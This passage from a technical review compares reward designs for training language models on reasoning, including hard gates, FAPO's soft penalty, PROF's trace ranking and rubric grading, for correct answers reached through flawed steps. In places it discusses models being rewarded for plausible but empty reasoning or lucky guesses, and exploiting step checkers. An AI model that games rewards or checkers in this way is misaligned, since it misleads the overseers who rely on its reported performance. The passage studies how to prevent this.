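Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, tested a similar change directly. They collected 151 exam problems, each of which introduces a new mathematical concept and asks three questions of increasing difficulty. The last question usually asks for a proof. During training, the model saw solutions to the first two questions as hints, and at test time it saw none. A judge model, o3-mini, gave each response a correctness verdict c of 0 or 1 and a process score p from 1 to 5. The reward was

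0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) if c = 1, and 0 if c = 0

Tu and colleagues call this a hard gate, but their gate variable c tests whether the answer is correct. A response judged correct earns at least 0.70 even with the lowest process score, so the process score only adds a bonus to correct answers. Checking the answer and checking the reasoning overlap more than usual here because a proof has no separate final answer to match. The judge had to compare the whole argument with a human-written solution and decide whether it was complete and valid, so an obviously flawed proof should already get c = 0. The experiment therefore cannot test what happens when a correct final answer loses its reward because of a bad step.

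It does show what happens when wrong responses can earn process points. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three versions of the reward, using expert-written hints each time.

| Reward for wrong responses | Accuracy | Problems solved out of 46 | Wrong responses with a process score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (their "hard gate") | 45.65% | 21 | 0.0% |
| Some ("soft gate") | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
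| Full process credit ("no gate") | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |

The versions rank in the order expected from the argument, but the best solved only three more problems than the worst. The paper also reports 41.30% as the accuracy of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with the full gate and the same kind of hints. The match is a coincidence, made more likely by the small test set, where any model that solves 19 of the 46 problems scores 41.30%.

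The gate was probably more important because Tu and colleagues sampled only two responses per problem. With two responses, GRPO turns any difference in reward, however small, into equal and opposite advantages of full size. Without the gate, if both proofs are wrong but one reads better, the model learns from that one as strongly as from a correct proof. The reward accounts for little of the method's overall gain, since training with the same reward and gate but with hints from unrelated problems gave no consistent improvement over GRPO without hints.

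Agrawal and colleagues use a different rule, which decides whether to score the steps by checking the answers across the whole group of traces for a problem. If some answers are correct and some are wrong, the method is plain GRPO with an outcome reward and ignores the steps. If all the answers are wrong, a PRM scores the steps and the model learns from those scores instead. If all the answers are correct, the PRM isn't used either. A flawed positive therefore always keeps the full credit for its answer, since its group contains at least one correct answer.

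Their ablation tests whether PRM scores should affect the reward when answer correctness already separates the traces. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, plain GRPO scored 39.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the gated method scored 41.6%. Using PRM scores on every problem, with no answer reward, reduced accuracy to 34.0%. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the gated method averaged 27.8%, compared with 24.8% for GRPO, though most of the gain came from one benchmark. These results support giving answer correctness priority over PRM scores, as both a hard gate and an answer-gated bonus do. They don't settle whether a correct answer with bad steps should lose its reward.

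### Credit for correct answers with bad steps

The most direct test of that question is a preliminary trial by Ding and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems in two runs. The comparison run rewarded only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The second run used a hard gate, in which a larger model, Qwen3-32B, looked for flawed positives, meaning correct answers reached through invalid reasoning, and these also received −1.

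The hard-gate run ended with clearly higher accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American competition, but it improved more slowly at first. Ding and colleagues conclude that flawed positives help the model early in training, when it can rarely produce a fully valid solution, and hinder it later. They then developed a milder penalty, and its harsher settings also scored higher.

This is encouraging for the hard gate, but the evidence is thin. The trial used one model and one small benchmark, and the researchers show two training curves without stating the final scores. They report only accuracy, so it is unclear how much the gate improved the traces. They also considered a 32-billion-parameter checker too slow for regular training, and a smaller one would make different mistakes.

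Shu and colleagues provide more numbers, but for a rule that is less strict than its description. Their model first decides whether a question needs reasoning at all, then reasons if necessary, and then answers. The reward is

R = 0.9 × (J × T × a) + 0.1 × f

J is 1 if the decision about whether to reason was right, and f again covers format. T is the thinking score, the average of three yes-or-no checks by a judge model, Gemini-2.5-Pro. The checks are whether the logic and calculations are sound, whether the claims agree with the image, the question and known facts, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

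The paper compares this product to a logical AND gate with "zero tolerance". The comparison is accurate for J, since a wrong decision about whether to reason cancels the credit for the answer, but not for T, because a trace that fails one of the three checks keeps two-thirds of its thinking score. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake but still reaches the correct answer and passes the other two checks, it receives 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 1.00 for a fully sound trace and 0.10 for a wrong answer. The rule is therefore a soft penalty for most flawed positives, and the reward falls to 0.10 only when a trace fails all three checks.

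The ablation used an eight-billion-parameter model to compare the product with a plain average of J, T and a. The table also includes the researchers' separate comparison with an answer-only reward. A dash means the paper gives no score.

| Reward | MathVision | LogicVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 49.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |
| Average | 46.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| Answer only | 47.3 | 61.4 | – |

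The average did worse than the answer-only reward on both benchmarks where all three scores are available, so adding step checks in the wrong way can be worse than leaving them out. But under the average, a wrong answer with a perfect thinking score and a correct decision to reason gets two-thirds of the maximum reward, the same as a correct answer with a thinking score of zero. The product removes the credit for both, and the ablation can't be used to tell which removal helped. The evidence from search agents and proofs suggests that removing credit for wrong answers accounted for much of the improvement.

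The comparison with the answer-only reward is more relevant to the choice developers face. The product also scored higher than the answer-only reward on two other benchmarks, by 3.2 points on WeMath and 1.6 on DynaMath. With two smaller models from another family, it scored 1.7 to 3.1 points higher on every benchmark tested. Part of the gain may come from J, since a version of the model that always reasoned scored 48.7 on MathVision, between the scores for the answer-only and full rewards.

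Shu and colleagues also report that all three thinking scores rose steadily during training with their reward. In a model rewarded only for correct answers, the scores stalled or fell, and the answers became increasingly disconnected from the reasoning. However, the product reward is calculated from these same scores, so training should raise them whether or not the reasoning improved by other standards.

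The next table shows the reward each published rule gives, assuming correct formatting and, for SAIL-RL, a correct decision about whether to reason. The last column applies each rule to the invented group from the first section, which has two valid correct traces, two flawed positives and four wrong traces.

| Rule | Valid and correct | Flawed positive | Wrong | Advantage of a flawed positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
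| Ding and colleagues' trial | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 |
| SAIL-RL, one failed check | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 | +0.58 |
| StructReward, no credited steps | 1.2125 | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| H2R, lowest process score | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | +0.63 |
| VeriGate | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 |

StructReward gives flawed positives a negative advantage even though it rewards them more than wrong answers. Its bonus is so much larger than the basic reward that a correct answer with no credited steps scores below the group average. The effect depends on the group containing valid traces and on the flawed ones earning almost nothing for their steps. If half of a flawed positive's steps match the reference and its last step agrees with its answer, its advantage in the same group is +0.49.

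### When every correct trace is flawed

The main drawback of a hard gate appears on problems the model can barely solve. Suppose three of eight traces reach the correct answer, but all three are flawed. With an answer-only reward, those three have an advantage of about +1.29 and the five wrong ones about −0.77, so the model learns to produce more traces like the three. With a hard gate, all eight traces get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

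An answer-gated bonus avoids this. Under StructReward's formula, three traces with correct answers but no credited steps earn 0.35 each, and five with wrong answers earn 0.10 each. GRPO rescales the difference, so the three again get an advantage of +1.29. So when a group contains no valid trace, one with a correct answer but flawed reasoning can be reinforced just as strongly as under an answer-only reward.

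Agrawal and colleagues give a formula for how often a group teaches nothing. If each of G traces independently earns the reward with probability p, all of them get the same result with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model answers a difficult problem correctly 10% of the time and each group has eight traces, an answer-only reward leaves 43% of groups without a signal. If 40% of the traces with correct answers contain flawed reasoning, a hard gate that makes no errors reduces the share of rewarded traces from 10% to 6%, and the share of groups without a signal rises to 61%.

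These losses add to an already serious problem. Agrawal and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had no correct answer in its group for 41.7% of the problems in MATH and 79.2% of those in DAPO-Math, a harder set. One pass through the training data reduced these figures by only about two points. For such groups, standard GRPO is left with only a term that pulls the model back towards its starting point. A hard gate cannot reduce the number of groups without a rewarded trace, and it increases that number whenever all of a group's correct answers come from flawed reasoning.

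The gate has the opposite effect on easy problems. If all eight answers are correct, an answer-only reward gives no signal. If only five of the eight traces are valid, a hard gate gives those five an advantage of +0.77 and the three flawed ones −1.29. For a problem that the model always answers correctly but with valid reasoning only 70% of the time, the gate reduces the share of groups that give no signal from 100% to about 6%.

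Cancelling the reward for invalid steps moves learning away from problems that the model can barely solve and towards those it already answers correctly. This fits Ding and colleagues' trial, where early gains were slow but the later result was better. They also found that correct answers with flawed reasoning were most common on problems the model rarely solved, which is where losing the reward signal does the most harm.

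The lost signal matters only if the flawed traces contained something worth learning. A defender of the gate can say they did not if all three successes were guesses. But if the traces were mostly sound attempts with a gap in the argument, the gate discarded the best material the model had produced for that problem.

### Keeping a learning signal

The simplest remedy is to sample more traces per group. In the example with p = 0.06, increasing the group from eight traces to 64, the number used in the original GRPO experiments, cuts the share of groups in which no trace earns a reward from 61% to about 2%. Any invalid step still cancels the reward, but generating the traces takes eight times as much compute, and the step checker has to read more traces that reach correct answers.

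Some developers avoid uninformative groups. Li and colleagues exclude any group whose rewards are nearly identical, and Shu and colleagues remove problems in advance if the model gets none or all of four attempts right. This saves computation and stabilises training, but the model learns nothing from the discarded problems. A filter that counts correct answers would also keep a problem for which every correct answer came from flawed reasoning, and that problem would still produce no signal under a hard gate.

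Delaying the gate is a more promising option. A developer could start with an answer-only reward, then cancel credit for flawed positives once the model regularly produces valid solutions. Ding and colleagues' trial suggests that this would keep the fast early gains, and their final method uses a soft penalty to make a similar transition gradually. The developer could also switch problem by problem, applying the gate only when a group contains at least one valid correct trace. In the group with three flawed successes, the model would then learn from the answers alone. The drawback is that the model may pick up bad habits before the gate takes effect.

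Another possibility is a smooth gate, which Verma recommends for the search agent. The agent's answer score F runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the answer matches the reference. The gate multiplies the points for behaviour by F/(1 + e^(−F)), which is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-right one and 0.73 for a perfect one. Verma argues that a gate with only the values 0 and 1 makes the reward jump at the threshold, which destabilises training and gives the agent no guidance when its answer is almost right.

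The first part of this argument is doubtful for GRPO, which uses only the reward's value and doesn't need its gradient. The second part is sound, because graded rewards produce fewer ties. Verma's gate depends on the answer, but the same idea works for steps. If the three flawed successes had step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, multiplying the answer score by the step score would give them advantages of +2.06, +1.15 and +0.23. The group would again provide a training signal, and it would favour the least flawed trace. But all three flawed traces would have a positive advantage, which the hard gate was meant to prevent.

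Graded scores also have to be reliable. Shu and colleagues found that training with yes-or-no verdicts from their judge led to higher accuracy on all three benchmarks, by 2.1 to 4.4 points, than training with scores anywhere between 0 and 1. They suggest that a judge cannot consistently tell a 0.7 from a 0.8, and that the resulting noise disrupts training. Averaging several yes-or-no checks, as their thinking score does, gives some gradation without requiring the judge to make such fine distinctions.

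Agrawal and colleagues' fallback could also work with a hard gate, although they designed it for an outcome reward. Whenever no trace in a group earned the reward, the model would learn from PRM scores for individual steps. Their method adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps, then compares that sum with the average over all steps in the group. Good early steps in a flawed trace could therefore still gain credit. But if all scores are positive, early steps tend to get more credit whatever their quality, because their sums have more terms.

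A more radical solution is to judge parts of the trace separately. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to decide whether a statement is true, false or undetermined given a set of facts and rules. Each response contains an argument for the statement, an argument against it and an argument that the information is insufficient. The first two include formal proofs, which the proof checker Lean verifies. All tokens in the response receive an advantage based on the final answer and the format. Each argument's tokens also receive a separate advantage based on the argument's correctness, its consistency with the final decision and the validity of any proof it includes.

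Under this scheme, a correct answer with a failed proof keeps its credit, but the failed proof lowers the advantage of its own section if other attempts at the same problem contain valid proofs. A valid proof can also earn credit when the final answer is wrong. The reward is therefore a sum, but a program checks the proofs, so the persuasive but empty reasoning that undermined the search agent is less likely to be rewarded. Chen and colleagues report average gains of 1.83% to 6.39% over the strongest baselines for three models. These figures do not isolate the effect of the reward, because the full system also uses Lean's error messages to repair failed proofs at test time. The approach also requires tasks that a program can translate into formal logic and responses that divide cleanly into sections, and most mathematical traces in ordinary prose meet neither requirement.

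## The view that flawed traces should be penalised or ranked lower

A hard gate treats a trace with a correct answer but flawed reasoning as a failure throughout training. On the intermediate view, the trace's value depends on what else the model can produce. It may be the best attempt at a problem the model seldom solves, but it should count for less once the model also writes valid solutions.

Ding and colleagues, who have developed this view furthest, call flawed positives "stepping stones". They found that flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved, as one would expect if models pass through flawed solutions on the way to valid ones. But when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share of its correct answers stayed at around 30%. They conclude that rewarding flawed and valid solutions equally traps the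 model in unreliable reasoning. Their account is plausible, but comparing easy problems with hard ones doesn't show how solutions to a single problem change during training, and easy problems may simply offer fewer chances to go wrong.

### A fixed penalty with a changing effect

Their method, FAPO, gives a reward of 1 to a valid correct trace, 1 − λ to a flawed positive and −1 to a wrong answer, so λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the rule is an ordinary outcome reward, and at λ = 2 it is a hard gate. Ding and colleagues use λ = 1 by default, which gives flawed positives a reward of 0, halfway between the rewards for valid correct traces and wrong answers.

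λ stays the same throughout training, but its effect changes because GRPO compares each reward with the group mean. Suppose a group contains V valid correct traces, W wrong ones and some flawed positives. A flawed positive has a negative advantage when the mean exceeds its own reward. All the flawed positives earn the same amount, so they can pull the mean towards their reward but never past it. The mean of the whole group is therefore above 1 − λ exactly when the mean of the other traces is:

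(V − W) / (V + W) > 1 − λ

Rearranging gives

V / W > 2/λ − 1

At λ = 1 the right-hand side is 1, so training starts to discourage flawed positives as soon as valid traces outnumber wrong ones. The number of flawed positives does not affect the sign.

The table applies five values of λ to two groups of eight attempts. The first is the invented group from earlier sections, and the second could come from the same problem later in training, when two more attempts succeed with valid reasoning.

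| λ | Reward of a flawed positive | Negative when V/W exceeds | Advantage with 2 valid, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | Advantage with 4 valid, 2 flawed, 2 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer only) | 1 | never | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 | +0.58 | 0.00 |
| 1 (default) | 0 | 1 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| 4/3 | −1/3 | 1/2 | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| 2 (hard gate) | −1 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

With the default penalty, training mildly encourages the flawed positives in the first group and mildly discourages them in the second.

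Because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, the size of λ matters only when a group contains valid traces, flawed positives and wrong answers. If a group has only flawed positives and wrong answers, any λ below 2 gives the same advantages as an outcome reward. If it has only valid traces and flawed positives, any λ above 0 gives the same advantages as a hard gate. The soft penalty therefore keeps the training signal that a hard gate loses on problems the model can barely solve, and still provides a signal when every answer is correct but some traces are flawed.

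When the step checker wrongly rejects a group's only correct trace, a hard gate loses the signal from that trace. Under a soft penalty, the trace still earns more than the wrong ones and keeps its full advantage.

This approach is weakest when a shortcut nearly always works. Suppose seven of eight attempts reach the right answer through the same unproved assumption and one attempt fails. Each of the seven gets an advantage of +0.38, and training will keep reinforcing the assumption until the model happens to write a valid solution. A hard gate would not reinforce the assumption, though it would not teach the model a better method from this group either.

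Ding and colleagues also derive a second threshold. When V/W exceeds 4/λ − 1, the penalty increases the standard deviation of the rewards, and they infer that the advantages of correct traces shrink, which would steady training. The inference fails because the penalty also lowers the mean reward. In a group of six valid traces, one flawed positive and one wrong answer, setting λ to 1 raises the standard deviation from 0.66 to 0.70, yet the advantage of a valid trace rises from +0.38 to +0.54. Their training curves were smoother with FAPO, and accuracy fell late in training only in the outcome-reward runs, but this argument does not explain either result.

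### Results with the soft penalty

Because Qwen3-32B was too slow to check every trace during training, the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model to do it. They collected correct-answer solutions from a range of models, had Qwen3-32B locate the first error in each solution three times, and kept only the solutions on which all three attempts agreed. They then trained the small checker on these by reinforcement learning. Its reward was 1 for correctly judging whether a solution was flawed and −1 for judging wrongly, minus a penalty that grew with the distance between the error it named and the labelled one. The penalty discourages the checker from guessing that a solution is flawed without finding the error. The checker runs in parallel with the rest of the system and adds less than 20% to training time.

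With this checker and λ = 1, Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics and compared it with the same model trained on an outcome reward. FAPO scored higher on all six benchmarks, averaging 54.8% accuracy against 51.0%. The largest gains were on AMC, a set of competition problems (91.6% against 85.0%), and on LiveCodeBench (33.6% against 28.6%), which tests programming rather than the mathematics used in training.

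On three of the benchmarks, they measured the share of correct answers that had flawed reasoning. The last column of the table multiplies accuracy by the share of correct answers without flawed reasoning, to estimate how often each model reached a correct answer through valid reasoning. Each cell lists the result for the outcome-reward model first and FAPO second.

| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | Flawed share of correct answers (%) | Correct and valid (%) |
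|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 38.9 → 42.4 | 15.5 → 7.1 | 32.9 → 39.4 |
| AIME25 | 29.5 → 33.5 | 10.9 → 1.7 | 26.3 → 32.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0 → 53.1 | 45.7 → 42.0 | 27.7 → 30.8 |

On the two AIME competitions, valid solutions increased by more than accuracy did, because some correct answers that had rested on flawed reasoning were now reached through valid reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning hardly changed. A model can pick the right one of four options for poor reasons far more easily than it can arrive at a three-digit AIME answer that way, and training on mathematics did little to fix this.

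The size of the improvement is uncertain because Qwen3-32B judged these traces and had also supplied the labels for the checker used in training, so FAPO was trained to satisfy a checker that imitated its judge. The researchers also examined by hand 20 correct answers from each model on each benchmark. They found flaws in 15 of 60 from the outcome-reward model and 9 of 60 from FAPO, a difference in the same direction that could easily be due to chance. Part of the improvement may also reflect a change of style, since the checker looks for the earliest error, even one that the model later corrects, and FAPO's traces became shorter as the model relied less on self-correction.

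The researchers also varied the penalty's strength on the seven-billion-parameter model. They labelled each setting by the ratio V/W at which flawed positives turn negative, and reported one performance score for each.

| Ratio V/W at the switch | λ from the formula | λ as printed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| never (outcome reward) | 0 | 0 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 36.8 |
| 1/2 | 4/3 | −1/3 | 39.6 |

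Two of the printed values do not fit the paper's formula, λ = 2/(ratio + 1). They equal 1 − λ, the reward for a flawed positive, so the researchers probably wrote the reward in place of the penalty. A λ of −1/3 would give a flawed positive a reward of 4/3, more than a valid trace receives, but they describe this setting as the more aggressive one. The ratios give the right order of penalty strength, and in that order every increase in the penalty raised the score.

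These results are good evidence that flawed positives should be penalised, but weak evidence that the penalty should be mild. The strongest penalty tested did best, and nothing in the scores suggests that a stronger one would do worse. The ablation does not include λ = 2. The researchers' earlier hard-gate run can't substitute for that test, because it used a much larger checker and they published only its training curve. They chose λ = 1 as the default so that the switch comes when valid traces outnumber wrong ones, on the principle that the majority should decide, but the ablation suggests that an earlier switch is better.

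### Ranking correct traces and dropping the weakest

A soft penalty needs a verdict on each correct trace. Ye and colleagues ask less of the checker, which only has to put the correct traces in order. Their method, PROF, works as follows in the main experiments:

1. The model writes eight traces for a problem, and a program marks the answers right or wrong.
2. A PRM scores every step, and the method averages the scores over each trace. It subtracts 10 from the average if the trace has only one step or has 30 or more, which sends a correct trace to the bottom of the ranking.
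3. The method separates correct traces from wrong ones and decides how many of each to keep. It keeps four in total, as close to two of each as the supply allows.
4. It keeps the correct traces with the highest averages. One version, PROF-POS, chooses the wrong traces at random. The other, PROF-BOTH, keeps the wrong traces whose steps look worst.
5. GRPO updates the model on the four remaining traces, with a reward of 1 or −1 for the answer alone.

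PROF uses the PRM scores to select which traces the model learns from, but not to calculate the reward. If it drops a trace with a correct answer but flawed reasoning, that trace has no direct effect on training, whereas a hard gate would push the model away from it. Any flawed trace that PROF keeps gets the same credit as a valid one.

The balancing rule determines how many correct traces PROF can drop.

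| Correct traces out of eight | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 |

When only one or two traces reach the correct answer, PROF keeps them, however bad their steps are. A lone flawed positive is grouped with three wrong traces and gets an advantage of +1.73. PROF is therefore largely consistent with the stepping-stone argument, since flawed positives keep their positive advantage when correct answers are scarce and may lose it when correct answers are plentiful.

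PROF's filtering depends on how many traces are correct, while FAPO's threshold depends on how many are valid. If six of eight traces are correct but all six are flawed, PROF keeps the two with the best scores and rewards both in full. If four of the six are valid and two are flawed, a perfect ranking removes both flawed traces but also two valid ones. If all eight are correct, the four that remain have equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them, although a soft penalty could have given them different rewards.

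The ranking misses many flawed traces. When Ye and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of a model's correct-answer traces, they removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% expected from dropping half at random. One likely reason is that the ranking averages step scores, so a single bad step hardly affects a long trace's score. Nineteen steps scored 0.95 and one scored 0.1 average about 0.91, which ranks above a trace whose steps all score 0.9. Ranking by the worst step is closer to the definition of a valid trace, but it gave lower accuracy (50.9% versus 51.7%). The researchers suggest that averaging helps when the PRM scores a step wrongly, because the average is less sensitive to a single score.

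The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. "Blended" means adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward.

| Starting model | GRPO | Blended | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

PROF-BOTH did not always beat GRPO, although Ye and colleagues describe both versions as consistently better. With the 7B model, it scored higher than GRPO on four benchmarks but lower on AIME24 (17.5% against 20.6%). With Llama, it scored lower on four of the five benchmarks and on average. The PRM came from the Qwen family, and Ye and colleagues suggest that PROF-POS works better than PROF-BOTH when the PRM is less reliable, because it does not use the PRM's scores to choose among traces with wrong answers.

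The PROF-POS result for the 7B model is doubtful. Its scores match those of a different variant in the paper's appendix, except for one digit on AMC23, and its printed average fits the appendix's AMC23 score. On the printed scores, PROF-POS is slightly below GRPO on four benchmarks, and its whole advantage comes from AIME24, which has only 30 problems.

PROF also had more traces to choose from in these runs, sampling eight per problem and training on four, while GRPO sampled four and used them all. In a separate comparison, Ye and colleagues counted the compute used for sampling, training and running the PRM, and PROF still gained more with equal compute. Its lead was largest on test problems that the starting model had never solved. Better reasoning habits learned on moderately difficult problems could carry over to these, even though PROF leaves flawed positives alone on hard training problems.

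The ranking itself seems to matter, since dropping traces at random while keeping the same balance was only slightly better than plain GRPO. But the ranking can be too selective. When the researchers kept four traces and increased the number sampled from four to 16, accuracy first rose and then fell. The more traces the PRM can reject, the more its scores shape the training data. The method also raised accuracy when the researchers combined it with a form of rejection sampling.

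The effect on trace quality was small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning in 6% of the correct test answers after PROF and 8% after GRPO. A Claude judge found flaws in 26% of the starting model's correct answers, so most of the decline seems to have occurred with the outcome reward alone, unless the two sets of problems differed in difficulty. Ye and colleagues also restarted correct solutions from each intermediate step and counted how often new continuations reached the right answer. The success rate was 9% to 37% higher for PROF, depending on the benchmark, which suggests that its intermediate steps were more useful, though not necessarily more valid.

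The case for PROF rests partly on the poor results of blending, but those results vary between studies. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026, a different group from FAPO's) reports that adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward raised the 7B model's accuracy on MATH from 69.8% to 71.0%. On AIME 2024, however, the share of problems solved at least once, averaged over different numbers of attempts from 8 to 128, was 38% with blending and 53% with GRPO. Blending can evidently help on problems like those in training but hurt performance on harder ones.

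### Ranking correct traces without dropping any

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) used a ranking of correct traces to set the reward for models that answer questions about images. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compares all the correct traces for a problem and sorts them into tiers. Each trace scores one point for every correct trace in a lower tier and half a point for every other trace in its own tier. The method divides each score by the number of other correct traces, subtracts the mean of the divided scores and adds the result to the basic reward of 1. Correct traces therefore earn between 0.5 and 1.5, and wrong ones earn 0.

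In the group with two valid traces, two flawed positives and four wrong answers, a judge that ranks both valid traces above both flawed ones produces rewards of 1.33 for the valid traces, 0.67 for the flawed positives and 0 for the wrong answers. After GRPO rescales these rewards, the advantages are the same as FAPO's with λ = 1. Ranking also matches FAPO in the second group, which has four valid traces and two wrong answers, and gives the flawed positives an advantage of −0.30. The two rules differ when the correct traces are all flawed or all valid. Ranking still gives a bonus to the least flawed trace when all are flawed, and it lowers the reward for some valid traces when all are valid but the judge prefers some to others.

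Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with several rewards and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. Besides accuracy, they measured how often the answer was correct and matched the conclusion of the reasoning. In one example that fails the second measure, the trace derives −11, but the model then gives the correct answer, 10.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Correct and consistent with the reasoning (%) |
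|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.0 | 47.3 |
| Answer only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Answer plus PRM score | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Answer plus separate grade from the judge | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Answer plus ranking by the judge | 55.9 | 54.7 |

Training on answers alone raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost none of the gain came from answers that the reasoning supported. This suggests that outcome rewards alone do not repair the reasoning. However, the measure is narrower than validity, because a trace can contain a bad step and still lead to the answer it gives. The advantage of ranking traces over grading them separately is also hard to interpret. The judge graded every trace but ranked only the correct ones, so a wrong answer could earn extra points only under grading.

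Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, rank correct traces more mildly. They first calculate GRPO's advantages from the answers, then add a multiple of each trace's PRM score. For wrong traces, they first subtract the average score of the wrong traces in the group, so that these traces gain nothing on average, however fluent they are. Correct traces keep their whole score as a bonus. A trace with a correct answer but flawed reasoning therefore gains less than a valid trace if the PRM detects the flaw, but the bonus never lowers its advantage.

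Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 74.9% on MATH-500 and 59.0% on AMC 2023. An outcome-reward baseline that sampled twice as many traces per problem scored 69.7% and 52.0%. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from ranking the correct traces. Much of it may have come from groups in which every answer was wrong, where the PRM scores still provide a training signal and plain GRPO provides none.

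Trainers can mark down lucky answers without a step checker. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) proposes cutting a trace shortly before its end, for example after 90% of the reasoning, sampling several new endings, and using their average answer reward as the reward for the trace. If a trace guessed correctly but only two of eight new endings match the reference answer, its reward falls from 1 to 0.25. Sampling eight endings per trace roughly doubles the sampling computation. The method suits guesses made at the last moment. It would not lower the reward for cancelling the 6s in 16/64, because every continuation from that step would also give 1/4.

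### Replacing the answer reward with a grade

All the rules so far base the reward on the answer and then adjust it for the steps. Mang and colleagues removed the separate answer reward. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, with points for choosing a strategy, carrying it out, checking conditions and linking the steps to the conclusion. The schemes had to accept any valid method. The researchers then trained a four-billion-parameter model to reproduce Gemini's marks, and used that model's mark, divided by ten, as the only reward.

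They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems with this reward and compared it with the same model trained on an outcome reward of 1 or 0. Both runs used PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO simplifies. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of N sampled solutions had the correct answer, and as verified if Gemini also found no flaw in at least one of those correct solutions. On AIME2024, with 1,024 samples per problem, 62.6% of problems were verified with the graded reward, compared with 26.7% with the outcome reward. The percentage solved was also higher with the graded reward, at 83.9% compared with 57.9%.

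This is the largest improvement reported for any of these designs, but the measure counts a problem as solved if even one of 1,024 attempts is valid. For the outcome-reward model, the score that requires valid reasoning levelled off at around 64 samples while the answer-only score kept rising, so further sampling mostly added correct answers with flawed reasoning.

The graded reward also changed how often different kinds of flaws occurred. Miracle steps, in which the right value appears without justification, fell from 175 cases to 50. Neglected conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the increase to longer and more complete solutions, which give more opportunities for small errors. In one example, the model correctly showed that applying a transformation twice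 returns a point to its starting position, gave the right answer, and then miscalculated a coordinate while checking its work. A hard gate would give that trace no reward, whereas a grader using a ten-point scale can deduct one point.

The counts leave out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks, on the grounds that a graded reward could not have corrected them. The 71% therefore applies only to flaws that the marking schemes could catch. Gemini also wrote the schemes, supplied the training marks and judged the results. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts on 88% of a sample and found no sign that it favoured either model.

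The effect looks smaller in that sample. The annotators found flaws in 38% of roughly 400 correct answers from the outcome-reward model and 33% of roughly 460 from the model trained on grades. Mang and colleagues collected these judgements to test Gemini, not to compare the two models, but these are the only judgements in the comparison that do not depend on Gemini.

Even a larger effect would not show that penalising flawed positives was responsible, because the graded reward both lowers the value of a correct answer with bad steps and gives partial credit to a wrong answer with good ones. Search agents and proof-writing models did worse when wrong attempts could earn points for their process. The same kind of credit did no visible harm here, perhaps because a marking scheme written for each problem is harder to satisfy with empty but plausible reasoning.

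## Filtering traces by their steps before fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can use step checks to choose which traces to train on, without designing a reward. A step filter extends ordinary rejection sampling. After discarding traces with wrong answers, the developer runs a step checker on the rest. Some filters discard every trace that fails the check, while others rank the traces with correct answers for each problem and keep the best few.

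Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces with correct answers, and 300 of them contain flawed steps. A checker that catches 70% of the flawed traces and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones leaves 90 flawed traces and 630 valid ones. The flawed share falls from 30% to 12.5%, but the training set shrinks by 28%. Only an experiment can show whether the model learns more from the 720 cleaner traces or from the full 1,000.

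Filtering discourages flawed reasoning less than a hard gate does, because it removes flawed traces without teaching the model to avoid them. But the developer only has to check the dataset once, before training, so they can use a checker that would be too slow for reinforcement learning. The model also has less opportunity to exploit the checker, unless the developer repeats the cycle of filtering and fine-tuning many times.

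### What a fair comparison needs

Filtered data can beat unfiltered data for reasons that have nothing to do with valid steps. An experiment that isolates the effect of a step filter would meet four conditions:

1. Both training sets come from the same pool of traces. Otherwise a better teacher model or easier problems could explain the difference.
2. Both sets contain only correct answers. Step checkers also tend to reject traces with wrong answers, so a filter can beat random selection just by doing the work of an answer check.
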